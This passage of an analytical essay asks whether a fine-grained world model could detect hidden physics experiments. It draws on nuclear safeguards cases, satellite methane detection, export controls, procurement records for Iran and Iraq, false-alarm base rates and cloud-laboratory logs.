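A world model that tracked chemicals by weight would miss small losses because of measurement error, as Rokkasho does, and it would lack Rokkasho's instruments. If a region used 1,000 tonnes of a solvent a year and the model knew the flows to within 1 per cent, the smallest detectable loss would be about 33 tonnes.

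### What more frequent balances gain

One remedy is to balance the material accounts more often, so that less material passes through in each period. If the error were proportional to throughput, monthly balances at Rokkasho would reduce the detectable loss from 246 kg to about 20 kg, and weekly ones to less than 5 kg. Lyman reports Miller's finding that weekly balances could detect the sudden loss of one significant quantity. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, because the operator has to clean out the equipment, measure everything and explain any discrepancies. Operators therefore estimate what is still inside the equipment while it runs. This method, called near-real-time accounting, is limited by the accuracy of those estimates.

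More frequent balances are also much better at finding sudden losses than slow ones. Bonner and colleagues simulated a year of monthly balances, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over the year. In one simulated plant, a simple monthly test detected 60 per cent of sudden losses that were three times the standard error of a month's balance. When a slightly larger total was lost in twelve equal parts, the test detected 7 per cent. Even the best possible test, designed with the pattern of the loss known in advance, detected only 15 per cent of the slow losses, compared with 98 per cent of the sudden ones.

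The slow loss is so hard to find in this plant because the measurement errors are similar from month to month. A scale that reads 1 per cent high in January will probably read high in February too, so adding up the months does not cancel the error. In another simulated plant, most of the error came from measuring a large stock. An overestimate of the stock at the end of January makes that month's MUF too low and February's too high by the same amount, so the errors largely cancel over the year. In that plant, two tests based on running totals, used together, detected 74 per cent of the slow losses.

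If someone spreads a removal over the year in the way that best avoids detection, one annual test is more likely to catch them than monthly tests. Some researchers in the 1980s believed that monthly balances would generally give a better chance of detection, but Bonner and colleagues recount how later work showed otherwise. The reliable advantage of monthly balances is speed, which matters because the IAEA's traditional goal for separated plutonium was to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month.

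Real plants have often done worse than the formula suggests. At the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, a broken feed pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or 24 significant quantities. According to Lyman, the operator had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational, but staff took eight months to notice the discrepancy and another month to confirm its cause. The accountants were still the first to notice, because several safety indicators were faulty.

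At a Japanese fuel plant in Tokai, the shortfall had reached about 69 kg by 1994, much of it powder stuck inside the equipment. The instrument for measuring this powder was accurate only to about 15 per cent, which on 69 kg is an error of about 10 kg. That is more than a significant quantity, so inspectors could not rule out a theft. The operator eventually spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment, which brought the unexplained amount below 10 kg.

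### Finding a single particle

Handling a material nearly always leaves traces of it on nearby surfaces. Inspectors collect these traces by wiping a surface with a very clean piece of cotton or cellulose, a method the IAEA calls swipe sampling. A laboratory first screens each swipe for radioactivity and for elements such as uranium and plutonium. It can then dissolve the whole swipe and measure the average composition, or pick out particles about a micrometre across and analyse them one at a time.

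A uranium oxide particle of that size weighs about 6 picograms (6 × 10⁻¹² grams), an original estimate based on its density. A significant quantity of plutonium is about 10¹⁵ times as heavy. If an experiment handles one gram of uranium and a billionth of it escapes, the loss is too small for any balance to detect but amounts to roughly 170 particles.

Analysing particles separately matters because an average can hide an unusual one. Suppose a swipe carries a million particles of natural uranium, which contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and one particle of the same size enriched to 77 per cent. The extra particle raises the average by less than 0.0001 percentage points. If analysts find that particle and measure it on its own, it is unmistakably enriched, because natural uranium cannot have that composition.

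Traces can also contradict a state's account of its past. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel in a single campaign. According to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019), isotopic analysis of inspectors' samples indicated three campaigns. The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but they could not show how much plutonium North Korea had extracted.

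This sensitivity also causes false alarms, because one particle on an inspector's sleeve can contaminate a sample. The IAEA therefore has its samplers work in pairs, with one person touching the cloth and the other handling everything else. They may also swipe their own hands and clothes before entering, so the laboratory can recognize anything they brought with them.

Inspectors also need access to the right room. States have accepted swipes at particular locations. The IAEA's stronger agreements also include provisions for sampling air, soil and water over a wide area, but the agency may not seek access for this until its Board of Governors has approved the method.

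Radioactive waste from reprocessing emits neutrinos, which pass through almost any shielding, but detecting the waste takes much longer from farther away. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* considers the waste from a full core of North Korea's small reactor, which would yield about 8 kg of plutonium. A one-tonne detector 25 metres away could find the waste in one to two years. At 100 metres it would need 50 to 200 years, largely because the operating reactor nearby also emits neutrinos.

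### South Korea's undeclared experiments

In 2004 South Korea disclosed several nuclear experiments that it should have reported years earlier. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes them in unusual detail. The experiments are a useful test because they were small, the country had been under inspection since 1975, and some of the work took place in a building that inspectors visited.

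| Activity | When | Amount | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment test | 1979–1981 | 700 g of uranium oxide used | IAEA enquiry based on open sources | 23 years |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | about 0.7 g of plutonium in the fuel | Two particles on swipes, then an admission | 15 years to the particles, 22 to the admission |
| Uranium metal production | 1980s | about 154 kg | IAEA inspections in 2004 | about 20 years |
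| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 200 mg of enriched uranium | South Korea's own declaration | more than 4 years |

The plutonium came from a small fuel assembly containing 2.5 kg of depleted uranium, which scientists irradiated in a research reactor in Seoul in 1981. South Korea told the IAEA when it moved the assembly to the reactor. In April and May 1982, the scientists dissolved the assembly and separated some of the plutonium. South Korea later put the amount in the resulting solution at under 40 milligrams. Its official inventory at the end of May still listed the assembly in the reactor core. The following year, it reported the assembly as a discarded item that had never been irradiated. South Korea did not enter the solution in the reactor's accounts or report it to the IAEA at the time.

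In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles of slightly irradiated uranium with plutonium on swipes from the shielded rooms beside the reactor. Nothing South Korea had declared could explain them. The method was fairly new for such rooms, so the IAEA treated the result cautiously and did not raise it until December 1999. South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium separation. Further samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, the IAEA asked for an explanation that December, and South Korea admitted the experiment in March 2004. By then, analysis of the samples could show that the separation had happened no later than 1982.

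The laser experiments were more recent and better hidden. Scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) were legitimately using lasers to separate isotopes of metals such as gadolinium. In early 2000 they used the same method on uranium. They started with 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal and produced 200 milligrams enriched to 10 per cent on average and up to 77 per cent. About 14 scientists took part, with permission from KAERI's president. South Korea said that its government knew nothing of the work until June 2004. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* suggests that KAERI thought it could keep the experiments secret because they involved so little uranium.

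The IAEA asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. The Additional Protocol, a new agreement giving inspectors wider access, came into force in February 2004. Inspectors entered the centre in March, but South Korea would not let them take swipe samples until it had submitted the declaration the protocol required. It submitted the declaration in August and included the experiments. The scientists had finished them four years earlier and dismantled the equipment.

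A material balance based on significant quantities could not have revealed either experiment. The plutonium was about one eleven-thousandth of a significant quantity, and the uranium-235 in the 200 milligrams was less than one three-millionth. The uranium metal, by far the largest amount, was only about 1.5 per cent of the 10 tonnes that make up a significant quantity. Some of the earlier laser work had used depleted uranium that was exempt from safeguards.

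Swipe samples found traces weighing almost nothing, 15 years after the experiment, at a site where the records were wrong. The IAEA did not use the method in 1982, so it could hardly have found them then. If a similar experiment took place in the same rooms today, inspectors would probably find traces much sooner. But more than six years passed between the discovery of the first particles and the admission, and better instruments would have shortened only part of that delay. The rest was spent confirming a surprising result and waiting for answers from people who had reason to withhold them.

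The argument that experiments show up in the model requires them to do so while the experimenters are still learning, and none of these did. By 2002 the IAEA had evidently found the building where the laser work was done, but it could not tell from outside that one of the metals had been uranium. The legal duty to declare worked better than any sensor, since South Korea disclosed the work six months after the protocol came into force. But that depended on a government willing to tell the truth once it knew. It is also impossible to say how typical the case is, because similar undiscovered experiments would not appear in any report.

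The IAEA concluded that the amounts were not significant but that the failure to report was a matter of serious concern, and it found no sign that the experiments had continued. Its inspectors also found a discrepancy between South Korea's account and the samples. South Korea said that some of its uranium came from a former coal mine, but the samples contained depleted uranium, which does not occur naturally.

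### How detection depends on the size of a release

Methane is probably the substance for which people best know how the chance of detection depends on the size of a release. It is a greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas equipment, so companies and governments want to find it. Researchers can test a detector by opening a valve, metering the flow and asking the operator what the instrument detected. By contrast, nobody can measure what share of secret nuclear experiments inspectors find, because nobody knows how many there are.

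Satellites and many aircraft find methane from the infrared light it absorbs. If a source releases Q grams per second into a wind of speed u, the extra methane above each square metre of a pixel of width w is roughly

Q / (u × w)

The atmosphere already holds about 11 grams of methane above each square metre, and the instrument has to distinguish added methane from this background. The table gives an original calculation for a satellite with 25-metre pixels, noise equal to 1 per cent of the background, and a wind of 3 metres per second. In the middle column, analysts look at one known site and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. In the last column, they search a whole image and accept a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per pixel, because an image can contain hundreds of thousands of pixels.

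| Release (kg per hour) | Chance of detection at a known site | Chance of detection in a wide search |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21% | below 0.1% |
| 50 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 95% | 8% |
| 150 | over 99.9% | 60% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 97% |

A search of a known site finds nearly every release of 100 kg per hour, while a wide search misses more than nine in ten. Real analysts can do better in a wide search, because a plume covers several pixels and has a recognizable shape. Doubling either the wind speed or the pixel width doubles the release needed for the same chance of detection. With pixels 7 kilometres across, as on some satellites that map the whole globe, a release at a known site would have to reach about 28 tonnes per hour to have a 95 per cent chance of being detected.

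Controlled tests give results in the same range. In the autumn of 2022, a team from Stanford University released methane in the Arizona desert while nine satellites passed overhead. Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues reported in 2024 that the groups analysing the images had correctly detected 46 releases and missed 41, with no false alarms. The smallest release detected was about 30 kg per hour. In a related test with more than 700 measurements, five aircraft systems consistently measured releases above 10 kg per hour, and two detected some below 5 kg per hour. In both tests the analysts knew where the gas might come from, so the results correspond to the middle column of the table.

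A 1-kilowatt laboratory burner uses about 70 grams of methane an hour. If someone left the gas on without lighting it, the leak would be about 140 times too small for the aircraft's detection limit of 10 kg per hour and more than 400 times too small for the best satellite result. As with electricity meters, only a sensor in the room can register a bench experiment, and a cheap gas alarm on the laboratory ceiling would soon detect this leak.

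The tests also measure only the chance of detection while the instrument is observing the site. If a release lasts an hour, a satellite passes once a day, and the timing is random, the chance that they coincide is one in 24. If the satellite has a 95 per cent chance of detecting the release when it passes over, the overall chance of detection is about 4 per cent.

### Treaty thresholds and the laboratory

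The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons in any amount, but what states must declare depends on quantity. A plant must be declared if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year of an industrial chemical that could be an ingredient for weapons but also has a large civilian market. For most other organic chemicals, the threshold is 200 tonnes. The limits are much lower for chemicals with few peaceful uses. Even for the most dangerous group, a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes does not have to be declared under the convention, although national law may require a licence.

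A chemist who makes two grams of a new organic compound is therefore at one hundred-millionth of the 200-tonne threshold. The negotiators had good reasons to set the threshold so high. Military use of chemical weapons took tonnes of material, and inspecting the world's many chemistry laboratories would be very expensive and expose commercial secrets. The declaration rules are aimed at scale-up (S in the earlier formula for a programme's footprint) and mostly don't cover individual experiments.

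This approach works for a known danger with a large scale-up. The IAEA's significant quantities rest on the same reasoning, since physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. For undiscovered physics, no one can say which material would matter, or how much of it. A regulator could set a low threshold to be safe, but would have to apply it to every material, and every laboratory in the world would exceed it.

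### Sensors for substances that nobody expects

Trace detection has a similar limitation. A methane satellite measures light at wavelengths that methane absorbs, so it would not detect a leak of hydrogen, which absorbs almost no infrared light. The IAEA screens its swipes mainly for uranium, plutonium and similar elements, and for the radioactive products of nuclear reactions. Those are sensible choices because physicists know which materials and reactions make a bomb.

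The official list can lag behind the science even for known substances. Neptunium and americium can both undergo fission, and the IAEA says americium may have the potential to be used in a nuclear explosive, but neither counts as nuclear material under the definitions in the IAEA's statute. The agency set out a separate monitoring scheme for them at the end of the 1990s, more than 50 years after chemists discovered them.

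Some instruments are less selective. A mass spectrometer sorts ions by their mass-to-charge ratio, so it can record a compound that nobody was looking for. But an ordinary sample of dust or river water contains many compounds that no one has identified, so an unfamiliar one is not evidence of anything in particular. An effect that left the chemistry unchanged, such as a new force between ordinary materials, would leave no compound to find.

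A sensor built for one purpose can detect something unknown if it produces the same kind of signal. In the 1960s the United States launched the Vela satellites to watch for gamma rays from secret nuclear tests. In 1967 they recorded a flash that did not look like a bomb. It was a gamma-ray burst from a kind of explosion in deep space that astronomers had not known about. Scientists at Los Alamos gathered more examples, worked out that the bursts came from neither the Earth nor the Sun, and published the discovery in 1973.

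The satellites could detect the bursts because they gave off enormous amounts of gamma rays, which the satellites already measured. Monitors might detect a new effect on a laboratory bench if it gave off heat, light or radiation that existing instruments could pick up. Otherwise, the only trace would be in the apparatus the experimenters had built to look for it.

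## Purchases, shipments and dual-use equipment

Buying experimental apparatus usually leaves records, such as an order, an invoice, and perhaps an export licence and a customs entry. An invoice gives the make and model of an instrument, whereas a meter reading shows only that something in the building draws 2 kilowatts. The purchase might therefore appear in a world model even if the apparatus were used to produce a new physical effect that no sensor could detect.

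### One instrument, many purposes

An inductively coupled plasma mass spectrometer ionizes a dissolved sample in very hot argon gas. Water companies use it to check for lead, geologists to date rocks, and nuclear laboratories to measure how enriched uranium is. It is dual-use equipment, meaning it has common legitimate uses but would also serve the experiment in question.

A world model that perfectly tracked power and mass in a laboratory would register when someone switched the spectrometer on, how many samples they ran and how much argon they used. But these measurements would not show what the work was for, because a sample containing lead can weigh the same as one containing uranium, and the spectrometer can run at the same power for both.

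Tracking chemical elements as well would distinguish the lead from the uranium, but it would not distinguish a geologist who measures uranium in groundwater from someone who measures it for a hidden project. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, defined a dual-use object as one that is neither legitimate nor forbidden in itself and whose status depends on intentions.

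Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on probabilities, makes the difficulty exact. For two possible purposes A and B,

odds of A after seeing the records = odds of A before × P(records | A) / P(records | B)

If the records are equally likely under both purposes, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Finer resolution helps only if it adds a quantity that differs between the purposes. When the South Korean scientists switched from using their lasers on gadolinium to using them on uranium, a record of the metal would have revealed the switch, but even a perfect record of the lasers would not have.

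### What the records contain

An order lists the item, the buyer, the price and the date. A shipping record adds weight, origin and destination. A service contract shows where an instrument is still in use years after its purchase. Staff records show whether a site has hired people who know how to run it. Different companies and agencies hold these records, and most have no reason to share them with each other.

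Governments cannot investigate the purpose of every sale, so they publish control lists of items that need an export licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) contain one such list, agreed between governments that coordinate their nuclear exports. These governments select items mainly by performance. The right-hand column below gives typical civilian uses and is not part of the list.

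| Equipment | Needs a licence if | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma mass spectrometer | it measures ions of 230 atomic mass units or more, with a resolution better than 2 parts in 230 | Testing drinking water |
| Tunable pulsed dye laser (most types) | it exceeds 30 watts on average and 1,000 pulses a second, with pulses shorter than 100 nanoseconds | Studying atoms and molecules |
| Electromagnetic isotope separator | its ion beams can carry 50 milliamps (mA) or more in total | Producing isotopes for medicine |

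The thresholds are based on knowledge of how people make bombs. The figures for the spectrometer reflect the masses of uranium atoms, which are about 235 and 238 units. According to a note in the guidelines, a single 50 mA source could produce at most 3 grams of highly enriched uranium a year. At that rate, accumulating the 25 kilograms that inspectors treat as a significant quantity would take more than 8,000 years. The power limit for the controlled type of carbon dioxide laser is 500 watts, but industrial ones that cut metal at several kilowatts are exempt because their beams are continuous or their pulses last too long.

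Nobody could choose such thresholds for an undiscovered effect, even on a broader list, just as nobody could set limits on materials for one. The UK government's *UK Consolidated Strategic Export Control Lists* (2025) sort the main dual-use goods into ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, all of them established technologies.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group also lists equipment by what it can do, whatever the buyer wants it for. The list includes separators for stable isotopes, since a machine that can separate isotopes of lead one mass unit apart can also enrich uranium. Licensing officials have to work out the purpose, so they ask the buyer to state the use and location and to give an assurance that the item will not be used for a nuclear explosive or in an uninspected fuel plant. Then they consider whether the item suits the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer.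 A "catch-all" rule extends licensing to unlisted items that are or may be intended for a nuclear explosive, but officials can apply it only if they have some reason for suspicion.

An exemption for basic scientific research affects the argument that experiments show up in the model. The controls on technology, meaning information such as designs and technical help, do not apply to such research. The guidelines define it as work done mainly to learn the fundamental principles of phenomena, without a specific practical aim. Early research into unknown physics would often fit that definition, but the equipment would still need a licence if it exceeded a threshold.

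### The procurement channel for Iran

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran produced some of the most detailed purchasing records required by any monitoring scheme. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. From January 2016, countries needed approval from the United Nations Security Council before selling Iran most items on the nuclear or dual-use lists.

The Procurement Working Group of the Joint Commission's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017) sets out what each proposal had to contain:

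- a description of the item
- the names and contact details of the exporter and importer
- the intended use and the address where it would take place
- a certificate of that use, signed by an Iranian authority
- the export licence number, contract date and transport details, before shipment.

The selling country also had to secure a right to verify on site how the equipment was used. The working group had 20 working days to make a recommendation, or 30 with an extension, and the Security Council then had five more to decide. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* objects that this was too little time to establish that a buyer was not military.

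Frazier (2024), in *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator*, counted only 52 proposals in almost nine years, about six a year. The Council had approved 37 and turned down five, and the sellers had withdrawn ten. The average proposal took 50 days. If a world model needed a record this good for every scientific instrument sold, somebody would have to review far more cases.

Even applying a threshold can be hard, as sales outside the channel show. In May 2016 and April 2017 the United Arab Emirates seized four shipments on their way to Iran: 40 pieces of tungsten, ten capacitors, a titanium rod and a plasma mass spectrometer. According to the United Nations' *Sixth report of the Secretary-General on the implementation of Security Council resolution* (2018), the manufacturing countries concluded that the tungsten and the capacitors fell outside the list. The tungsten pieces were not more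 than 90 per cent tungsten. The spectrometer did meet the criteria, so its sale needed approval, but this did not show what the buyer wanted to measure.

The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2019) records that the country that made the spectrometer was still investigating in June 2019, at least two years after the seizure. Officials in the country that made the titanium rod said they would have to physically examine the rod to confirm the exporter's view that it was not on the list. The Washington Institute's *In the Scramble to Save the Iran Deal, Don't Forget Procurement* criticizes the procedure because no outside body checks the manufacturing country's answer.

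The channel also depended on continued political agreement. The United Nations restored its earlier sanctions on Iran in September 2025. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* describes a June 2026 meeting at which Russia and China still denied that those sanctions were in force, and Liberia proposed a temporary reporting system to fill the gap in oversight.

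### Iraq's electromagnetic plants

Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq secretly built an industry to enrich uranium. Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who uncovered it, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the whole weapons effort cost perhaps $5–10 billion and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Even a very coarse model could have registered a project of that size.

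Iraq relied most on electromagnetic separation. In this process, a machine fires a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter uranium-235 ions more sharply than those of the uranium-238 ions, so the two land in different collectors. The United States used this method to enrich uranium for the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. In 1991 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called it "an old, expensive, energy-intensive technology", and hardly any experts expected a country to choose it.

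The main plant stood at Tarmiya, 45 kilometres north of Baghdad, and cost an estimated $2–3 billion. Its largest building measured about 80 by 120 metres, and two buildings beside it held more than a hundred one-megawatt transformers. A substation on the site could supply 175 megawatts, nearly as much as CERN uses at its peak. A Yugoslav firm constructed the buildings to Iraqi designs, and the Iraqis then used the plans for a duplicate plant 500 kilometres away.

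During the war, Western analysts identified Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. It had no air defences and lacked the rings of fencing one might expect around a secret plant, though inspectors later learned that the whole surrounding area was closed to civilians. Early in the war, an American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. This convinced the Americans that the site mattered, and they destroyed it and its duplicate without knowing what it was for.

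Inspections in Iraq made that clear. The first United Nations inspectors, in May 1991, could rule out centrifuges and missiles, and the power supply and layout suggested electromagnetic separation. Around the same time, an engineer fled Iraq and described working on a huge electromagnetic separation project. In late June, inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound, climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. They caught up with the convoy, which was carrying parts of the separators, and photographed it. Iraq then admitted to the programme.

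Monitors had even less chance of recognizing the experiments that came before the plant. In the early 1980s, Iraqi scientists built several generations of prototypes at the Tuwaitha research centre. IAEA inspectors regularly checked two reactors there, but their job was to account for declared nuclear material, not to search buildings. The first ion sources produced 0.5 mA, a hundredth of today's control threshold, and the production version reached 150 mA.

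Davis and Kay write that all the materials, machine tools, vacuum parts and electronics were uncontrolled and available to any research laboratory. They leave open whether the quantities should have raised questions. If so, a model that added up many unremarkable orders might have detected the scale-up, although it would have needed some hypothesis about their combined purpose.

Iraq's other attempts give mixed evidence about export controls. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had rejected gaseous diffusion, another enrichment method, partly because they expected the purchases to attract attention. The controls had some effect, but Iraq turned to a method that hardly anyone was watching for. For its centrifuges, it obtained controlled steel and machinery from many Western suppliers. Some machines came with fittings made for centrifuge parts. Such fittings are the best kind of purchasing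 evidence because they have so few other uses that they leave little doubt about a machine's purpose, but inspectors found them only after the war.

Gsponer (2001), a physicist, disputes the accepted view that nobody outside Iraq knew of the programme. He says he worked out in 1979 that Iraq intended to use electromagnetic separation. He did not report this until 1995, after the programme had become public, so his account is weak evidence of what governments could have known. If his account is true, he succeeded because he considered a possibility that others dismissed.

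The discovery in Iraq changed export controls and inspections. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* dates the Nuclear Suppliers Group's first dual-use list, with some 65 items, to a revision in 1992–1993. The IAEA's leaders had previously refused to work with intelligence agencies, but the teams in Iraq used intelligence from governments to choose many of their targets. The failure in Iraq also led to the Additional Protocol, the agreement that later gave inspectors access to South Korea's laser centre.

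These changes would make a second Tarmiya much easier to recognize. They would help less with a plant that exploits undiscovered physics, because analysts would again see a large building with a large power supply and try to match it to something they already know.

### Ten programmes among a million sites

Few monitored sites will house a hidden programme, so alarms from even an accurate monitoring system are hard to interpret. Suppose there are a million sites where people could run experiments, and ten of them house a hidden programme. A monitoring system detects 99 per cent of hidden programmes and gives a false alarm at 1 per cent of ordinary sites. These numbers are invented for this calculation, and the detection rate is generous.

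On average the system finds 9.9 of the ten programmes. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms (1 per cent of 999,990), so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

That might be tolerable if somebody could check every alarm. If an inspection takes one team a week, 10,000 inspections take about 200 team-years, which a group of rich countries could pay for. But the next round of monitoring would bring more false alarms, and the inspectors would have to recognize a hidden programme when they saw one.

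Combining signals can reduce the number of inspections. Suppose that purchases, electricity use and staffing each give a signal with the same error rates, and monitors act only when all the signals they use raise an alarm. If the errors are independent, each extra signal removes 99 per cent of the remaining false alarms, and with three signals about ten alarms in eleven are real.

The errors are often not independent, because ordinary work can trigger every signal for the same reason. A university group that starts a legitimate project with a powerful laser will buy the laser, hire someone to run it and use more electricity. The last two columns of the table show the results if one ordinary site in 1,000 sets off every signal in this way, the other false alarms are independent, and each signal's overall false alarm rate is still 1 per cent.

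| Signals required | Programmes found | False alarms, all independent | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms, some shared | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,011 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,011 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 | 1 in 11 | 1,081 | 1 in 111 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 | 10 in 11 | 1,001 | 1 in 104 |

When the signals share causes, the second still helps a great deal, but the third adds almost nothing. The thousand busy laboratories would still be flagged however many signals of this kind the monitors added. Half the alarms would be real only if no more than about ten ordinary sites in the million resembled a hidden programme in every record.

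Requiring every signal also misses more programmes when each signal is less sensitive. If each of three signals independently detected only half of the hidden programmes, requiring all three would find about one of the ten.

An extra signal would be useful if it separated the thousand laboratories from the ten programmes. An unannounced visit might do that, as in Iraq, and so might asking the staff what they hope to find, but a second electricity meter would not.

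### Few suppliers

The best reply to these difficulties is that monitors can watch a few suppliers instead of a million sites. Many advanced experiments depend on parts that only a few companies can make, such as specialized detectors, precision optics and fast chips. ASML, a Dutch company, supplies the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced computer chips. Such suppliers know most of their customers and often install and service what they sell.

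The benefit can be large. Suppose only 2,000 of the million sites own a certain part, and every hidden programme needs it. With the same error rates, even a single signal would give monitors about 20 false alarms among the ordinary owners and 9.9 real alarms, so about one alarm in three would be real.

Tracking purchases of a rare part can reveal every hidden programme only if they all need that part. This is nearly true of centrifuge programmes, which need unusual steel and fittings. It was not true of Iraq's electromagnetic separators, the discovery of fission, or Thompson's evolved circuit, which ran on a commercial chip. Nobody can tell in advance whether the decisive experiment will use a rare part when nobody understands the physics.

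Supplier records also cover first sales better than later ownership. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's list covers both new and second-hand equipment, but its rules apply to transfers to other countries. When one laboratory sells an instrument to another in the same country, the maker may not learn of the sale unless the new owner asks for service.

Shared university equipment raises another difficulty, because dozens of research groups may use one mass spectrometer in a central facility. The purchase record lists only the university as the buyer, while the facility's booking system shows who used the instrument and for how long. A graduate student may need only an afternoon of the time the group has already booked to follow up on an unexpected result.

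An experiment on existing equipment may involve no purchase, in which case the fixed equipment, F₀, is zero in the earlier formula for a programme's footprint. If instruments last 15 years and wear out at a steady rate, three years of complete sales records would cover only a fifth of those in use. A register of existing instruments could fill that gap, and seems feasible for a few rare types. Monitors could use it to identify who was able to do an experiment, but not who was doing one.

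### Laboratories that record every instruction

Automated laboratories could supply much of the missing detail. A cloud laboratory lets customers run experiments remotely. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes these laboratories as fully automated and modular, with AI agents to help customers plan and analyse the work. According to The Scientist's *How Cloud Labs and Remote Research Shape Science*, software coordinates the instruments, chemical stocks and robots. The robots can act only on instructions, so the operator can keep a complete log of those instructions.

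Such a log is much finer-grained than any record discussed so far. It names each compound, so it would register even a swap between two compounds of equal mass. In a report from a short research competition, Gault argues that a digital protocol has enough structure for a program to trace where each material came from and which steps it went through. Gault's prototype checks protocols against written rules, and Gault proposes an audit log that nobody can alter as the next step.

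SIPRI discusses cloud laboratories because they strain export controls. Control lists are designed for goods and technology that move between countries, but a customer abroad can use a cloud laboratory's instruments without importing any of them. The operator becomes the main source of information about the work, so monitors depend on its willingness to keep and share a log.

Inferring a workflow's purpose from the log is a separate problem. In *OmnyraCloud*, another competition entry, Mathew observes that a workflow can have a dangerous aim even when each step is harmless on its own. Existing biological screening mostly checks DNA sequences, and such a workflow may contain no synthetic DNA. Mathew's program therefore uses a language model to examine the whole protocol in five stages and rate its risk along several dimensions.

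This approach is sensible for dangers that biologists can describe, but nobody knows what a dangerous workflow in undiscovered physics would look like. A program that instead flagged every unusual workflow would again raise mostly false alarms.

The log also covers only the work done in that laboratory, and most bench science is still done by hand and recorded in notebooks. Unlike an electricity company, the operator of a cloud laboratory can ask what an experiment is for before running it, and refuse if the answer is unconvincing. This is closer to restricting experiments than to detecting them.

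## What resolution is practical, and restricting actions instead

The operator of a cloud laboratory can read the instructions before an experiment starts. Elsewhere, monitors depend on the world model's resolution, and cost limits that resolution long before thermodynamics does.

### A fine model of everywhere

The Earth has about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land. The table gives an original estimate of how many cells a model of that land would need and how much storage they would fill, if each cell held 100 four-byte quantities. The last row assumes that the world's buildings have about 250 billion square metres of floor, with ceilings 3 metres high.

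| What the model covers | Cells | One snapshot | Hourly snapshots for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, in 10-metre squares | 1.5 × 10¹² | 600 terabytes | 5 exabytes |
| Land, in 1-metre squares | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 60 petabytes | 530 exabytes |
| Building interiors, in 10-centimetre cubes | 7.5 × 10¹⁴ | 300 petabytes | 2,600 exabytes |

At a resolution of 10 metres, the first snapshot would fit on twenty large hard drives, so storage is not an obstacle. But a 10-metre square can contain a whole laboratory. A 1-metre square is about the size of a bench, but it includes every storey of the building, so distinguishing a bench from the one on the floor above requires a model of the interior.

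Satellites already photograph nearly all land at 10-metre resolution every few days, and researchers have made global maps from the images. These maps typically give each square one of about ten labels, such as cropland or built-up area. One label holds far less information than 100 quantities, and the maps don't show the insides of buildings. Commercial satellites can photograph chosen places at about 30-centimetre resolution.

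Models that simulate how the world changes are much coarser. Weather centres run global forecasts with cells roughly 10 kilometres wide, and a few research groups have reached about 1 kilometre. At that width, simulating a year can take several days on one of the largest supercomputers. With cells 100 times narrower, there would be 10,000 times as many, and the time step would usually have to be 100 times shorter so that the wind cannot cross a whole cell in one step. A simulation that took three days at 1 kilometre would therefore take a million times as long at 10 metres, or about 8,000 years.

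Verifying is harder than simulating because a verifier has to cover every state the world might be in. The pendulum model described earlier had two variables with 200 values each, which gave 40,000 states. Ten such variables give about 10²³ states, and every model in the table has far more than ten variables. Dalrymple and colleagues propose building large models out of smaller modules and splitting the proof in the same way. That avoids listing every combination of states, but only if the modules affect one another in limited ways that the builders can write down.

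Extra cells also don't improve detection unless sensors supply the data to fill them. Sensors are affordable if monitors choose where to put them. Suppose the world has a million sites where people could run experiments, as in the earlier example, and each site has 20 rooms. Putting a fast electricity meter in every room would take 20 million meters, fewer than the number of smart meters Britain has installed. Those meters could detect changes of about 30 watts. In a building with only one meter, an experiment lasting a few hours needs a load of a kilowatt or more to show up. An experiment in a garage that nobody put on the list of sites may not show up at all. A resolution of one room and 30 watts is probably close to the practical limit for electricity, and it depends on knowing which rooms matter.

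### Adding detail only where it is needed

The Open Agency Architecture proposes modelling chemistry only where a chemistry experiment is taking place, which would greatly reduce the computation needed. Dividing a cubic metre of bench space into 1-millimetre cubes takes a billion cells, so a model could cover 1,000 benches with fewer cells than it needs to cover the world's land at 10-metre resolution.

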